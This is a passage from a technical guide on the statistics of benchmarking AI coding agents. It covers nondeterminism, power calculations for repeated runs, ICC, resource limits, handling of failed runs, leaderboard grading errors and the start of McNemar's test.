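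One reason is that computers round after each addition, so the order of a sum can change its result. With three significant digits, adding 4 to 1,000 twice gives 1,000, because each sum rounds back down. Adding the two 4s first gives 1,008, which rounds to 1,010. A commercial server processes many customers' requests in one batch, and the size of the batch affects how the server groups its sums. The probabilities for the same prompt therefore shift slightly with traffic. If two tokens are nearly tied, a tiny shift can change which one is more probable.

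Hosted models give different answers to the same prompt mainly because server load varies, according to Thinking Machines Lab (quoted in Willison, 2025). The company's engineers wrote replacement routines whose results do not depend on batch size. *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026) reports that these routines gave identical outputs in 1,000 repeated runs of a small model but reduced the server's throughput by about 61.5%. Researchers who use a hosted commercial model cannot install them. Hardware and numerical precision also affect results, and users often cannot control the hardware, so *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) measures accuracy at temperature 0 across 12 runtime configurations.

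The environment also adds variation. A test may time out because the machine is busy, a web page may change, or a service may refuse a request. Fixing the random seed, the number that starts the sequence of random draws, does not prevent any of this, but replaying recorded tool responses and using snapshots of the environment can remove some of it.

The last source is the choice of tasks. A different sample of 200 bugs from the same population would give different success rates even if neither system's behavior varied between runs.

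### Ten full passes per setting

Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, measured how much scores vary when the tasks stay the same. They tested three open-weight models: Qwen3-32B, DeepSWE-preview (Qwen3-32B with further training on coding) and the larger Devstral-2. Each model ran in two harnesses, the minimal nano-agent and the more elaborate R2E-Gym, both at a recommended temperature and at 0. For each of these 12 settings they ran ten full passes of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified, which produced 60,000 trajectories. The mean success rates were as follows, with the standard deviation across the ten passes in brackets, in percentage points:

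| Model and harness | Recommended temperature | Temperature 0 |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B, nano-agent | 16.4% (0.7) | 16.4% (1.2) |
| Qwen3-32B, R2E-Gym | 23.9% (1.4) | 22.3% (1.8) |
| DeepSWE-preview, nano-agent | 31.4% (1.0) | 20.4% (1.0) |
| DeepSWE-preview, R2E-Gym | 34.4% (1.5) | 19.2% (1.5) |
| Devstral-2, nano-agent | 63.5% (1.1) | 63.8% (1.6) |
| Devstral-2, R2E-Gym | 34.9% (1.5) | 35.4% (1.7) |

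The best and worst of the ten passes differed by 2.2 to 6.0 points. At the median standard deviation of 1.5 points, two passes of the same agent differ by more than 2 points about a third of the time. A 2-point improvement measured from one pass of each system may therefore be due only to variation between runs.

Temperature 0 did not reduce the spread for any of the six pairs. The spread was larger for four of them, though a standard deviation from ten passes is too imprecise to prove that temperature 0 makes scores less stable. It lowered DeepSWE-preview's score by 11 points in one harness and 15 in the other. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, advises against lowering the temperature to reduce noise, partly because doing so changes the system under study. It can also turn variation between runs, which repeated runs can average out, into variation between tasks, which they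 cannot. For example, a model that gets one yes/no question right 60% of the time and another 40% of the time may, at temperature 0, always get the first right and the second wrong.

The trajectories diverged within the first 1% of their length. Two runs of DeepSWE-preview in nano-agent first differed at a median of token 5 at the recommended temperature and token 56 at temperature 0. In one example at temperature 0, two runs of Qwen3-32B on a Django task began with the same 93 tokens. One then continued with a plan to "search for" a class, the other with a plan to "check" the source code. The first run looked in a single file and inserted the new method in the wrong place, which broke the program. The second looked through the whole directory and solved the task.

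Chance decided the outcome of many tasks. DeepSWE-preview in R2E-Gym solved 52.9% of tasks at least once in five attempts but only 15.5% in all five, so it solved 37.4% of tasks in some attempts and failed them in others. The experiment covers one benchmark, and neither harness summarizes its history when it grows long, although many commercial products do. Bjarnason and colleagues expect results to vary more on longer tasks, but they did not test this.

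### How many passes detect 1 or 2 points

The *power* of an experiment is the probability that it detects a real difference of a given size. Researchers commonly aim for 80% power and accept a 5% risk of declaring a difference when there is none.

Suppose each system gets n full passes, and the score of a single pass has standard deviation σ. The mean of n passes has variance σ²/n, so the difference between two such means has standard error σ√(2/n). At the 5% level, a difference counts as significant if it exceeds 1.96 standard errors. For the estimate to clear that bar 80% of the time, the true difference Δ has to lie another 0.84 standard errors above it:

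Δ ≥ (1.96 + 0.84) · σ√(2/n)

Solving for n gives

n ≥ 2 · (2.80)² · (σ/Δ)²

With σ = 1.5 points and Δ = 2 points, n must be at least 15.7 × 0.5625 = 8.8, so each system needs 9 full passes. Halving Δ to 1 point quadruples the minimum n to 35.3, which means 36 passes, while a Δ of 5 points requires 2 passes.

These numbers do not apply to benchmarks of other sizes, because σ depends on the number of tasks. With 200 similar tasks, σ would be √2.5 times as large, and detecting a 2-point difference would take about 22 passes. The calculation also does not include uncertainty from the choice of tasks, because σ comes from repeated runs on the same 500 tasks.

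### Better on these tasks, or on tasks like these

A researcher comparing two systems can ask whether one is better on the tasks in the benchmark or on the whole population of tasks from which the benchmark was drawn. *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* points out that enough runs can answer the first question to any precision. The answer to the second remains uncertain even if the researcher knows each system's success probability on every benchmark task exactly.

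The answers can differ in practice. *Contain, Conform, Compare (Extended Version)* (Nguyen, 2026) tested a change to a small coding agent on 128 tasks from 19 repositories, with four runs per task. The changed agent solved 118 of 512 runs and the original solved 97, a gain of 4.1 percentage points. This gain was 2.9 times the standard deviation expected from run-to-run noise, so the change very probably helped on those 128 tasks. But most of the net gain came from three repositories with only 27 of the 128 tasks. A test that allowed for differences between repositories gave a one-sided p-value of 0.04. Nguyen had set a limit of 0.025 in advance, and so reported the gain as not confirmed.

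A formula shows how tasks and runs contribute to the uncertainty. Both systems attempt the same N tasks, m times each. On any task, an attempt has a true success probability p and therefore a variance of p(1 − p), which is 0.25 for a coin flip and 0 for a task that the system always solves or always fails. Let v be the average of this within-task variance, assumed equal for the two systems. Let w be the variance, across tasks, of the true difference between their success probabilities. The observed difference on one task then has variance w + 2v/m, and its mean over N independently drawn tasks has variance

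(w + 2v/m) / N

This formula simplifies Miller's, which allows v and m to differ between systems. For a claim about the benchmark's own tasks, the formula omits w.

For the example study, suppose that v = 0.10 and w = 0.02 (both invented). The value of v is realistic, since a standard deviation of 1.5 points on 500 tasks implies a v of about 0.11. With these values, the standard error from the choice of tasks is about a third of that from single runs, which is also plausible. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) compared pairs of models on the same questions and usually found more noise from the runs than from the choice of questions. The same ratio was about a sixth for two versions of a model on SWE-bench Verified, and typically less than half on a mathematics benchmark.

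With 200 tasks, and $8 for one run of both systems on a task, the standard errors and the power to detect a true gap of 4 points are:

| Runs per task | Cost | Standard error, these tasks | Power | Standard error, tasks like these | Power |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $1,600 | 3.2 points | 24% | 3.3 points | 23% |
| 5 | $8,000 | 1.4 points | 81% | 1.7 points | 64% |
| 10 | $16,000 | 1.0 points | 98% | 1.4 points | 81% |
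| Unlimited | – | 0 | 100% | 1.0 points | 98% |

The example study needs about 10 runs per task because it makes a claim about bugs like these 200. About 5 would be enough for a claim about only these 200 bugs. Adding more runs can't reduce the standard error for the wider claim below √(0.02/200), or 1.0 percentage points.

A single pass has low power, and it would also overstate the team's advantage whenever it found a significant one. The observed gap must exceed 6.5 points (1.96 × 3.3) to be significant, so any significant result in the team's favour would overstate a true gap of 4 points by more than half.

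The standard errors would be much larger if each system were tested on different tasks. The same bugs tend to be hard for both systems, and comparing the systems bug by bug cancels out that shared difficulty. With two separate random samples of 200 bugs and ten runs each, the standard error would be 3.8 points instead of 1.4.

The formula also assumes that the tasks are independent, but bugs from the same project may not be. When Miller accounted for questions that share a text passage, the standard error on one reading benchmark tripled. Suppose the 200 bugs come from 20 projects, ten from each, and the true differences for two bugs in the same project have a correlation of 0.1. This correlation multiplies w by 1 + 9 × 0.1 = 1.9. Detecting a difference of 4 points would then take more than 70 runs per task, so drawing the bugs from more projects would be a far better use of the money.

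### The intraclass correlation

The *intraclass correlation* (ICC) summarizes how much of the variation in a single system's results comes from differences between tasks:

ICC = b / (b + v)

Here b is the variance across tasks of the system's true success probability, and v is the within-task variance, as before. The ICC is 1 if each task always gives the same result and 0 if all tasks have the same chance of success. For pass/fail results with an average success rate p, b + v = p(1 − p). The single agent in the example has p = 0.6, so b + v = 0.24. Its b is 0.14, so the ICC is 0.14/0.24 = 0.58.

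Psychologists and medical researchers have long used the ICC to judge how reliable their measurements are. Mustahsan, Lim and colleagues (2025), in *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations*, applied it to agents. They ran GPT-4o and GPT-5, both with web search, 64 times on each of 165 questions from GAIA, a benchmark of research and reasoning questions at three levels of difficulty:

| GAIA level | GPT-4o: success rate | ICC | GPT-5: success rate | ICC |
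|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 22.7% | 0.56 | 62.3% | 0.77 |
| 2 | 23.2% | 0.66 | 54.2% | 0.75 |
| 3 | 6.6% | 0.30 | 44.2% | 0.63 |

The estimates settled after 8 to 16 runs per question on the two easier levels and after about 32 on the hardest. Mustahsan and colleagues recommend reporting the ICC beside every success rate so that readers can judge how far to trust a single run. They also argue that when a developer replaces one part of an agent system, a higher success rate is trustworthy only if the ICC rises too.

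That second recommendation is doubtful, because the ICC depends on the questions as much as on the agent. On level 3, GPT-5 had the higher ICC, but the published figures imply that it was less consistent from run to run, with a within-task variance of about 0.09 against 0.04 for GPT-4o. GPT-4o's ICC was low mainly because it failed nearly every question, so its scores varied little between questions. The rule can also reject real improvements. On 50 questions from FRAMES, GPT-5 had a lower ICC than GPT-4o (0.50 against 0.74) but scored 14 points higher, a gap of about twenty standard errors of run-to-run noise on those questions.

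When planning an experiment, researchers can calculate v from the ICC, using v = (1 − ICC) · p(1 − p). They can't calculate w from it, because the ICC describes one system and w describes the difference between two. Researchers can also calculate the ICC with configurations in place of tasks, as Wiedmann and colleagues did to work out how many runs they needed to compare configurations reliably.

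Counting repeated runs of a task as if they were new tasks can make the standard error much too small. One formula in Mustahsan and colleagues' paper counts runs this way, although the intervals in their results are much wider than it would give. *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework* simulated the effect with 20 tasks and 20 runs of each. The correct standard error for the population was 7.3 points, while treating the 400 runs as independent gave 2.5.

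### When repetition costs too much

Ten runs per task would cost the example study $16,000, more than many research groups can spend on one comparison. Bjarnason and colleagues, who needed about 3,500 hours of GPU time for the models they hosted themselves, acknowledge that the expense is a problem for universities.

A single pass can be enough if the researcher expects a very large effect. In the example study, one pass has 80% power to detect gaps of at least 9.3 points (2.80 × 3.3). A researcher who can run only one pass can calculate the minimum detectable gap in advance and decide whether the experiment is worth running.

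*More tasks* usually give better value than more runs. For a fixed total number of runs, N × m, the term 2v/(N·m) stays the same, while w/N shrinks as N grows. If tasks cost nothing, the best plan is therefore to run each task once and use as many as possible. Tasks do cost something, since someone has to build and check them. Suppose each costs $20. These designs all have 80% power to detect 4 points on tasks like these:

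| Runs per task | Tasks | Cost of runs | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,080 | $8,640 | $30,240 |
| 5 | 295 | $11,800 | $17,700 |
| 10 | 197 | $15,760 | $19,700 |

The number of runs per task that minimizes total cost is √((2v/w) · (cost of a task / cost of one run of both systems)), which here is √(10 × 20/8) = 5. Extra tasks from an existing benchmark are free, so the researcher should use all of them before repeating any.

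Some questions can only be answered with more tasks. The single agent with three attempts and a selector led the team by 2 points at equal cost. If v and w are the same for that comparison, no number of runs on 200 tasks gives 80% power to detect a 2-point gap on tasks like these, and the study would need at least 393 tasks. The team has to gain 5 points to justify its cost. If its true gain is 4 points, showing that it falls short requires detecting a 1-point difference, which takes at least 1,570 tasks.

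A *pilot* supplies the values of v and w. For a task with success rate p̂ in m runs, p̂(1 − p̂) · m/(m − 1) is an unbiased estimate of the within-task variance, and v is its average over tasks. To estimate w, the researcher takes the variance of the observed differences between the systems and subtracts 2v/m. Estimating run-to-run noise from the scores of a few full passes wastes most of the data. In Wang's simulation of five passes over 100 questions, the variance of that estimate was about 500 times as large as that of the question-by-question estimate.

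A small pilot still leaves w uncertain. With 40 tasks and five runs of each, an estimate of 0.02 has a standard error of roughly 0.014, so planning for a larger value is safer. If the design is too complicated for a formula, the researcher can simulate it. *Does Multi-Agent Collaboration Pay When Agents Serve Users?* (2026) estimated the spread of task difficulty from pilot runs and simulated 400 experiments for each candidate design. The simulations showed that the simplest form of the planned analysis would find a non-existent effect about 20% of the time.

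Pilot experiments are unreliable for choosing the best of several variants. Nguyen compared variants of the coding agent on 48 tasks, with two runs each, and three times tested the leader on new tasks. The first leader beat the original agent by 6.2 points in the pilot but trailed it by 0.35 on the new tasks. The second went from 1.0 points ahead to 0.39 behind. Only the third, the agent with the unconfirmed 4.1-point gain, kept most of its 5.2-point pilot lead. Nguyen estimates that the top-scoring of five variants would lead by 2.4 points on average even if none of them differed from the original, and that ranking variants reliably would take about 830 runs of each.

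*Sequential stopping rules* let the researcher end an experiment early. Checking after each batch and stopping at the first significant result is not valid, because every check adds another chance of a false positive. With five evenly spaced checks at the 5% level, the overall risk rises to about 14%. *Stop Guessing When to Stop Testing* (Arviv, Greenewald and colleagues, 2026) recommends group sequential testing, a method from clinical trials that fixes the number of checks in advance and applies a stricter threshold at each. In the version they use, the threshold for five checks is about 2.41 standard errors instead of 1.96.

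They list other reasons to stop, such as an estimate that is already precise enough or a useful gain that has become unlikely. The example study could run in five batches of 40 tasks and stop once the team is clearly ahead or a 5-point gain is no longer plausible. Each batch should contain new tasks drawn at random, since rerunning old tasks does not provide independent evidence about other bugs.

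The savings are smaller when the systems have similar scores. *Are We Testing Too Much?* (2026), a survey of ways to shorten evaluations, warns that close competitors may need almost the full benchmark. A researcher who expects two systems to differ by about 4 points should therefore have the money for the whole experiment before starting.

Stopping early is easier when the aim is to measure one system. *Knowing When to Stop* (Pilditch, 2026) describes a program from the UK AI Security Institute that stops repeating a question, or a whole group of questions, once the estimate is precise enough or has almost stopped improving. In nine tests with about 200 items and ten planned runs of each, the program cut the number of runs by 57% to 97% and changed the score by at most 2.2 points. The tests used exam questions and writing prompts, so the reduction could be different for agents. Early stopping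 is riskiest when success is rare, as it may be when an agent tries to break into a network, because the experiment may end before the first success. The program therefore multiplies its uncertainty estimate by five when the estimated success rate is below 1%, so that it keeps sampling for longer.

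## Running the experiment and checking the measuring code

With ten runs per task, the example study has 4,000 runs to start, grade, log and price. The evaluation pipeline that does this can distort the results in ways that are hard to notice. If a machine runs out of memory during a repair, or the grader never starts, the results file usually shows a zero, just as it does when the agent writes a bad patch.

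### The order of work

A sensible order for the example study is:

1. Freeze the versions of both configurations, the task environments and the grader.
2. Run control submissions through the whole pipeline.
3. Pilot both systems on a few extra bugs, set the resource limits, and write down the rules for reruns and exclusions.
4. Draw up a ledger of all 4,000 planned runs, with the two systems interleaved in time.
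5. Carry out the runs and record how each one ended.
6. Count the runs that infrastructure failures ended, and rerun them.
7. Apply the exclusion rules, and only then compare the scores.

The hardest parts of an experiment to freeze are those that someone else operates. In *Trust and Task Completion in the World of Consumer AI Agents* (2026), one of the models was available from several hosts, so the researchers fixed a single host and repeated any run that another host had partly handled. Tasks that depend on the internet can also change after release. In *Benchmarks as Software*, Buchanan, Zhou and colleagues (2026) audited the 89 command-line tasks in Terminal-Bench 2.0 and found that later changes to software packages, websites or other outside resources had caused problems in 12 of them.

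Running the reference solutions again just before the experiment catches many such changes, provided they run under the same limits as the agents. Submitting a deliberately wrong answer can reveal a grader that accepts outputs it should reject. The grader for one Terminal-Bench task did this because a broken build had left it with no correct answer to compare against. The average pass rate on that task fell from 53.3% to 36.7% after the repair.

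Interleaving the two systems' runs protects the comparison from conditions that change during the experiment. Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* (2026) mentions that pass rates seem to vary with the time of day, probably because models respond more slowly when traffic is heavy, though Anthropic has not measured this formally. If the single agent ran on Sunday night and the team on Monday morning, the team might time out more often just because traffic was heavier. The researcher should run both systems on the same bug close together in time, in random order and on the same kind of machine, and spread the ten repetitions over several days.

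The ledger prevents runs from being left out of the results unnoticed. *AGIBenchmark* (2026) checks every summary against a list of 1,080 planned runs, with separate labels for runs that failed, were ended by the infrastructure or never started. Such accounting is rare. *Rollout Cards* (Masters, Liu and Albrecht, 2026) inspected 50 popular code repositories for training and evaluating agents and found none that reported the number of failed or skipped runs beside the main score.

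### Setting memory and time limits

Terminal-Bench 2.0 recommends an amount of memory and processor power for each task, but laboratories can enforce the recommendation in different ways. The software that runs containers has two settings, the amount it guarantees and the amount at which it kills the container. Anthropic set both to the recommended amount when it ran the benchmark on its own cluster, so a brief spike in memory use could end a run that was going well. Its scores did not match the public leaderboard, which used a provider that enforced the limits more leniently.

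Anthropic then tried six settings, from strict enforcement to no limit, with the same model, harness and tasks. The main results were:

| Kill limit | Infrastructure errors | Success rate compared with the strict limit |
|---|---|---|
| The recommended amount | 5.8% | – |
| Three times that amount | 2.1% | about 2 points higher (p = 0.40) |
| None | 0.5% | 6 points higher (p < 0.01) |

Tripling the limit removed almost two-thirds of the infrastructure errors without clearly raising the success rate, because most of the runs that crashed under the strict limit would have failed anyway. Removing the limit reduced errors by only another 1.6 percentage points but raised the success rate by nearly 4 points. Fewer crashes can account for at most 1.6 points of that increase. The rest probably came from solutions that need more memory than was previously available.

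For example, one task requires fitting a Bayesian network, a type of statistical model. Some language models start by installing the usual Python data science packages. This works when there is plenty of memory, but under a strict limit the installation uses it all up. An agent can also solve the task by implementing the mathematics using only Python's standard library, so the memory limit partly determines which approach the benchmark rewards.

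Moderate headroom therefore prevents spurious failures, but adding much more also makes some tasks easier. Anthropic recommends specifying both numbers for each task and choosing a kill limit at which the score differs only by noise from the score under strict limits. For Terminal-Bench 2.0, it suggests three times the recommended amount. This much headroom may still affect scores despite the p-value of 0.40, and a 2-point difference would matter in a close comparison. Anthropic advises scepticism about leaderboard leads below 3 points unless the set-ups are documented and matched.

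The effect is smaller for bug repair. On 227 SWE-bench problems with ten runs each, five times the memory raised the score by 1.54 points. Anthropic tested only its own models, so others may respond differently. In the example study, the same memory limit could hurt the team more if the reviewer runs a large test suite while the coder's programs are still in memory.

In 2026, the Terminal-Bench team used Anthropic's method to set the time, processor and memory limits for version 4.0 of its benchmark. It ran the tasks with ample headroom, then looked for reasonable limits that did not affect the final scores. Every task now has an eight-hour time limit, which leading models rarely or never reach. Most of the remaining errors are refusals and outputs that exceed the model's token cap. Claude Sonnet 5 still timed out sometimes, and it used 21.6 billion tokens on the benchmark, compared with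 6.5 billion for Claude Opus 5.

Terminal-Bench's *Leaderboard Integrity and Timeouts* (2025) describes how the maintainers removed a top-ranked entry because its developers had allowed 30 minutes for every task. Most tasks in the benchmark's first version had a five-minute time limit, and the change raised the limit on 75 of 80 tasks. The developers resubmitted with the correct limits and regained first place.

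Time limits can create large differences between harnesses. Buchanan and colleagues tested GPT-5.4 on version 2.1 in the Codex and Terminus-2 harnesses. Codex led by about 20 points under the standard time limits, but the gap closed when both had up to 32 times as long. With GPT-5.4 mini, the gap shrank from 30 points to 5. Codex's lead came mostly from speed, but a reader of the standard scores could have mistaken it for a difference in what the two harnesses can solve.

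The example study's claim is about whether the systems repair bugs, not how quickly. A tight time limit would hurt the team more than the single agent, because the team's roles take turns. The researcher should use the pilot to find a time limit that neither system often reaches, and control spending with a separate token limit.

### Timeouts, refusals and crashes

Even with good limits, some runs will end early. Suppose that, in one full pass of the example study, failed connections to the model end 6 of the single agent's 200 runs and 12 of the team's, since the team makes twice as many model calls. Connections are more likely to fail during long runs on hard bugs, so only a third of the lost runs would have succeeded (all these numbers are invented). The gap between the systems then depends on how the researcher treats the lost runs:

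| Treatment | Single agent | Team | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rerun them, with the expected results | 120/200 = 60.0% | 128/200 = 64.0% | 4.0 points |
| Count them as failures | 118/200 = 59.0% | 124/200 = 62.0% | 3.0 points |
| Drop them | 118/194 = 60.8% | 124/188 = 66.0% | 5.1 points |

Dropping the lost runs puts the team above the 5-point threshold at which it is worth its cost, because this removes more of the team's hard bugs. Counting them as failures penalizes the team for making more calls over a bad connection. *SpatialBench* (2025), a benchmark of biological data analysis, counts crashed runs as failures and calls this conservative. It is conservative for a single system's score, but in a comparison it favours the system that lost fewer runs.

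If reruns are impossible, the researcher can report bounds, as *AGIBenchmark* plans to do for runs that remain unscorable. Here the team's lead would be 0 points if all its lost runs had failed and all the single agent's had succeeded, and 9 points in the opposite case. Eighteen lost runs out of 400 therefore leave it uncertain whether the team was ahead at all. In 2025, OpenAI tested o3 and o4-mini on only 477 of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified because of infrastructure problems, according to Epoch AI's *Why benchmarking is hard*. The 23 missing tasks are 4.6% of the benchmark, which is larger than the gap between many neighbouring entries on a leaderboard.

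Reruns are appropriate only when the agent did not cause the failure. *InfraBench* (2026), which tests agents on administering computer systems, bases the decision on whether the agent has started work. If the environment fails to start, the run is not scored and is repeated. Once the agent starts work, every run counts, even if the agent disables its own network connection, so an agent cannot get another attempt by breaking its environment. This rule is easy to apply, but it counts a provider's outage in the middle of a run against the agent. *Accelerate Bench* (2026), where agents make programs faster, sorts failures by cause instead. Timeouts and exhausted memory count against the agent, but if a connection is lost or a machine is cancelled, the run is continued or replaced with a new one. The benchmark set aside 341 runs for such infrastructure reasons and scored 768.

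Whether to rerun an agent must never depend on its score. An agent that succeeds 60% of the time would reach 84% if every failure were retried once. In *Accelerate Bench*, whether a run counts depends only on when and how it ended.

*Timeouts* should be included in the score, because the time limit is part of the configuration. The grader should still check the work the agent left. *Harness or Model?* (Arjmandi, 2026) found that 22 of 81 coding runs cancelled at the time limit had already produced a patch that passed the tests. In the Terminal-Bench data of Buchanan and colleagues, 11.8% of graded timeouts passed. A developer could use a patch that passes, so the example study should count it as a success. If the agent must announce when it has finished, the researcher might reasonably count such a run as a failure, but must decide this before seeing the results.

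*Refusals* are failures when the claim is about how many jobs a system completes, since the user gets nothing. They should still be counted separately, because a model that declines a task may well be able to do it. If the claim is about whether a model could break into a network, a refusal is not evidence that it couldn't. Removing tasks that models refuse, as Terminal-Bench 4.0 did with two tasks, makes the remaining scores easier to interpret as ability but changes which tasks the scores cover.

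*Crashes* should be traced to their cause before they count against a model. In *MANGO Arena* (2026), where models place orders for companies in a simulated supply chain, the environment treated each failed model call as an order of zero and logged it as a rule violation. This affected 22 of DeepSeek's 288 calls and 8 of GPT-6 Luna's. Luna had exceeded an account limit of 20 requests per minute, and its failures disappeared once the software stayed within the limit. In DeepSeek's seven remaining failures in the next round, the model had used its entire allowance of 12,000 output tokens on hidden reasoning and never wrote an answer. Those seven should count against DeepSeek because they reflect its behaviour under that token cap, whereas Luna's failures were an infrastructure problem.

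A missing patch is also usually the agent's own failure. Masters and colleagues compared two published sets of results on SWE-bench Verified that used the same version of GPT-4o. The harness SWE-agent submitted no patch for 50 of the 500 tasks, and Agentless submitted none for 4. Agentless leads by 15.6 points if missing patches count as failures and by 13.3 if they are left out. The larger figure is right for a claim about the share of bugs repaired, unless an outage prevented the submissions.

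Some exclusions are justified, for instance when a simulated user gives the agent false information. The consumer-agent study found errors in 11% of its simulated user's decisions. It excluded a result only if the error could have changed a criterion that the run had failed. This rule can only remove failures, so it might have inflated the scores. To check, the researchers restored the excluded results and recalculated, and no system's completion or trust rate changed by more than 0.8 points.

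### Four errors in two public leaderboards

A pipeline can also produce wrong results from runs that finish normally. Liu (2026), in *Silent Instrument Errors Reorder Agent Leaderboards*, recalculated parts of two carefully maintained leaderboards from their published records, without running any agents. These were the Holistic Agent Leaderboard (HAL) and the leaderboard of τ²-bench, a successor to the customer-service benchmark τ-bench. Liu found four errors, all of which had produced plausible numbers.

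The most consequential error concerned runs that were never graded. HAL had tested nine models on τ-bench's airline tasks in two harnesses, Tool-Calling, which is written for the benchmark, and Generalist, which is meant for any kind of work. On the 41 of 50 tasks whose reference solution reads or changes the airline's database, Generalist scored 13 points lower than Tool-Calling, and it scored lower with eight of the nine models. A reader could conclude that making an agent general-purpose lowers its accuracy.

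However, τ-bench grades a run only when the conversation formally ends. This happens when the agent calls a tool that ends it, such as a transfer to a human, or when the simulated customer replies with a stop signal. Generalist often completes its work, sends the customer a closing message and exits. The simulated customer usually doesn't send the stop signal, so the grader never compares the database with the correct one, and the pipeline records a score of zero. τ-bench had graded 98% of Tool-Calling's runs but only 51% of Generalist's.

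Liu replayed the agents' recorded actions in the benchmark's environment and graded the remaining runs by the original rule. Generalist's accuracy rose from 30% to 43% while Tool-Calling's barely changed, which closed the overall gap between them. Generalist still scored lower with seven of the nine models, but mostly by a few points, too small a difference to be meaningful with 40 to 82 runs per model.

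Most of Generalist's gain came from tasks that require no change to the database. On these tasks, the benchmark's rule passes any run that leaves the database unchanged, so an agent can pass without doing anything. Applying the rule to all runs makes the comparison fairer, but it doesn't make either score a good measure of skill. On the tasks that do require a change, Generalist's accuracy rose from 28% to 33%. All 23 newly passing runs contained the required change, so HAL had recorded solved tasks as failures.

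The second error doubled some reported costs. HAL's logging software records a model call at two levels when one library passes the call to another. Both records contain the same token count, and the pipeline added them together. Reported usage was exactly twice the true figure in 70 of 134 full passes and correct in 46. For example, the listed cost of Tool-Calling with Claude Opus 4.1 was $149.98, but the true cost was $74.99. Because only some costs doubled, the error changes which agents offer the best accuracy for their cost, so HAL's findings about that trade-off need recalculating.

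In the third case, the archived records listed the grader's actions as the agents' own. To find the correct final state of the database, τ-bench's grader runs the reference solution in the agent's environment, which adds those actions to the list of the agent's actions. Liu found the grader's actions in 68% of 2,334 airline records. In 58 records, the agent had used no tools, yet the list contained the complete reference solution. Someone who studied these records, or trained a model on them, would credit the agent with work it didn't do.

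The fourth case arose in τ²-bench, which lets users regrade old trajectories with new code. The regrading program recognized one type of run by the agent's exact name. Four files of telecom tasks used a slightly different name, so the program rebuilt the environment without the simulated user's tools. It printed warnings about individual calls but still returned a score for each file, and the four scores fell by 59 to 82 points.

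Correct changes to a grader can also change how systems rank. An announced repair to τ²-bench's banking grader moved one model from ninth place to a tie for fifth. Revised criteria for 14 of the 50 airline tasks changed 77 of 800 verdicts and shifted models' scores by −7 to +2.5 points. The release containing the airline revisions listed them but included no warning that old and new scores were not comparable.

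Liu reported the three HAL errors on 3 September 2026. By 7 October the maintainers had reproduced all three in their own archive and added notices to the leaderboard. The airline page now describes Generalist's scores as a lower bound. As of 3 November, however, the HAL maintainers had not changed the archive or recalculated the costs, and the τ²-bench maintainers had not replied to a separate report.

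Two leaderboards are too few to show how common such errors are, but the errors also occur elsewhere. Arjmandi had to correct the cost figures in an earlier version of the harness comparison because the software had misread the usage data. Even after the correction, 58 runs had no usage record. Depending on which harness those runs belonged to, one harness cost between 0.7 and 2.3 times as much per solved task as the other, so it is unclear which was cheaper. Auditors also make mistakes. In a first count, Liu looked for the grader's actions only at the end of each record and missed 73 graded runs, but later corrected the error.

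### Checks and their expected values

Liu proposes several inexpensive checks that would have exposed these errors. Adapted to the example study, and with a few additions, they are:

| Check | Expected value | Likely cause of another value |
|---|---|---|
| Planned runs with a recorded ending | 4,000 of 4,000 | Lost or skipped runs |
| Graded fraction of the runs that agents finished | 100% for each system | A harness ends runs in a way that doesn't start the grader |
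| Reported cost divided by the cost of top-level calls | 1.00 | Double counting, especially if the value is 2.00 |
| Cost of top-level calls divided by the provider's bill | Close to 1 | Missing usage records or wrong prices |
| Grader's actions in the agent's record | 0 | The grader and the agent share a log |
| Grader versions in use | 1 | An update during the experiment |
| Verdicts that change when the same grader scores the stored patches again | 0 | Unreliable tests or a faulty replay |

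A top-level call is one that is not nested inside another record of the same call. The researcher should calculate every value separately for the single agent and the team, because a graded fraction of 75% for the whole experiment could mean 98% for one system and 52% for the other.

The check on actions requires the pipeline to label each logged action as the agent's, a simulated user's or the grader's. The grader should also work in its own copy of the environment. Removing the grader's actions afterwards is unreliable if they are unlabelled, because they appeared in the middle of some HAL records.

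A useful test of the whole chain is a scripted agent that submits the reference solution through each harness and ends the run the way that harness normally does. In HAL, such an agent would have scored zero on tasks it had solved in Generalist, and the maintainers could have found the fault before testing any model. It makes sense to run the scripted agent and all the checks after the pilot, when faults take little work to fix, and again once the experiment is complete.

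If the grader has to change after the runs have begun, the researcher should regrade all the stored runs from both systems with the new version. The researcher should then publish each system's score before and after the change, and list each changed verdict with the reason for it. The regrading program should stop with an error if too many replayed actions give different results from the originals. Users can now tell from Terminal-Bench's version numbers how much work a change requires. A change in the first number means they must run the agents again, a change in the second means they must regrade stored runs, and a change in the third means they can keep the old results.

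Liu also recommends that the published dataset include a machine-readable list of known errors that gives the affected records and a rule for correcting them. A notice on a website doesn't reach people who have already downloaded the data.

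## Testing whether a difference is real

Once the runs have verdicts, the researcher should plot the results task by task, estimate the difference between the systems, calculate an interval for it, test it, and ask whether a difference of that size matters. The plot comes first because it can reveal a fault that makes the other steps pointless.

### Plotting the tasks

A useful plot for the example study has one point per bug, showing the team's success rate over ten runs minus the single agent's over ten runs. The plot shows whether an average gain comes from small improvements on most bugs, large improvements on a few, or a mix of gains and losses in which each system solves bugs the other can't. A point at −1 means the team failed every run and the single agent passed every run, so a group of them from one repository suggests a broken environment.

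The handbook *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (August 2026) gives an example from its author's evaluation tool. In a single run on five tasks, one configuration led the baseline by an average of 0.054 on a scale from 0 to 1. A difference of +0.300 on one task added 0.060 to that average, which accounted for the entire lead. The author then ran both configurations three more times. Both scored 0.800 on that task every time, and the average lead shrank to +0.0035, with a 95% interval from −0.0005 to +0.0074. The original lead had come from one unusually low baseline score on that task.

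### One run per task

Suppose the example study has only one full pass per system. Both systems attempted the same 200 bugs, so each bug falls into one of four groups (invented numbers, as before):

| | Single agent solves | Single agent fails | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Team solves | 102 | 26 | 128 |
| Team fails | 18 | 54 | 72 |
| Total | 120 | 80 | 200 |

The estimated difference is (26 − 18)/200, or 4 points. The 156 bugs on which the systems agree don't favour either one. *McNemar's test* therefore uses only the 44 *discordant* bugs, which exactly one system solved. If the systems were equally good, each of these bugs would be equally likely to go to either, like a coin toss. The exact p-value is the probability of a split at least as uneven as 26 to 18 in 44 tosses:

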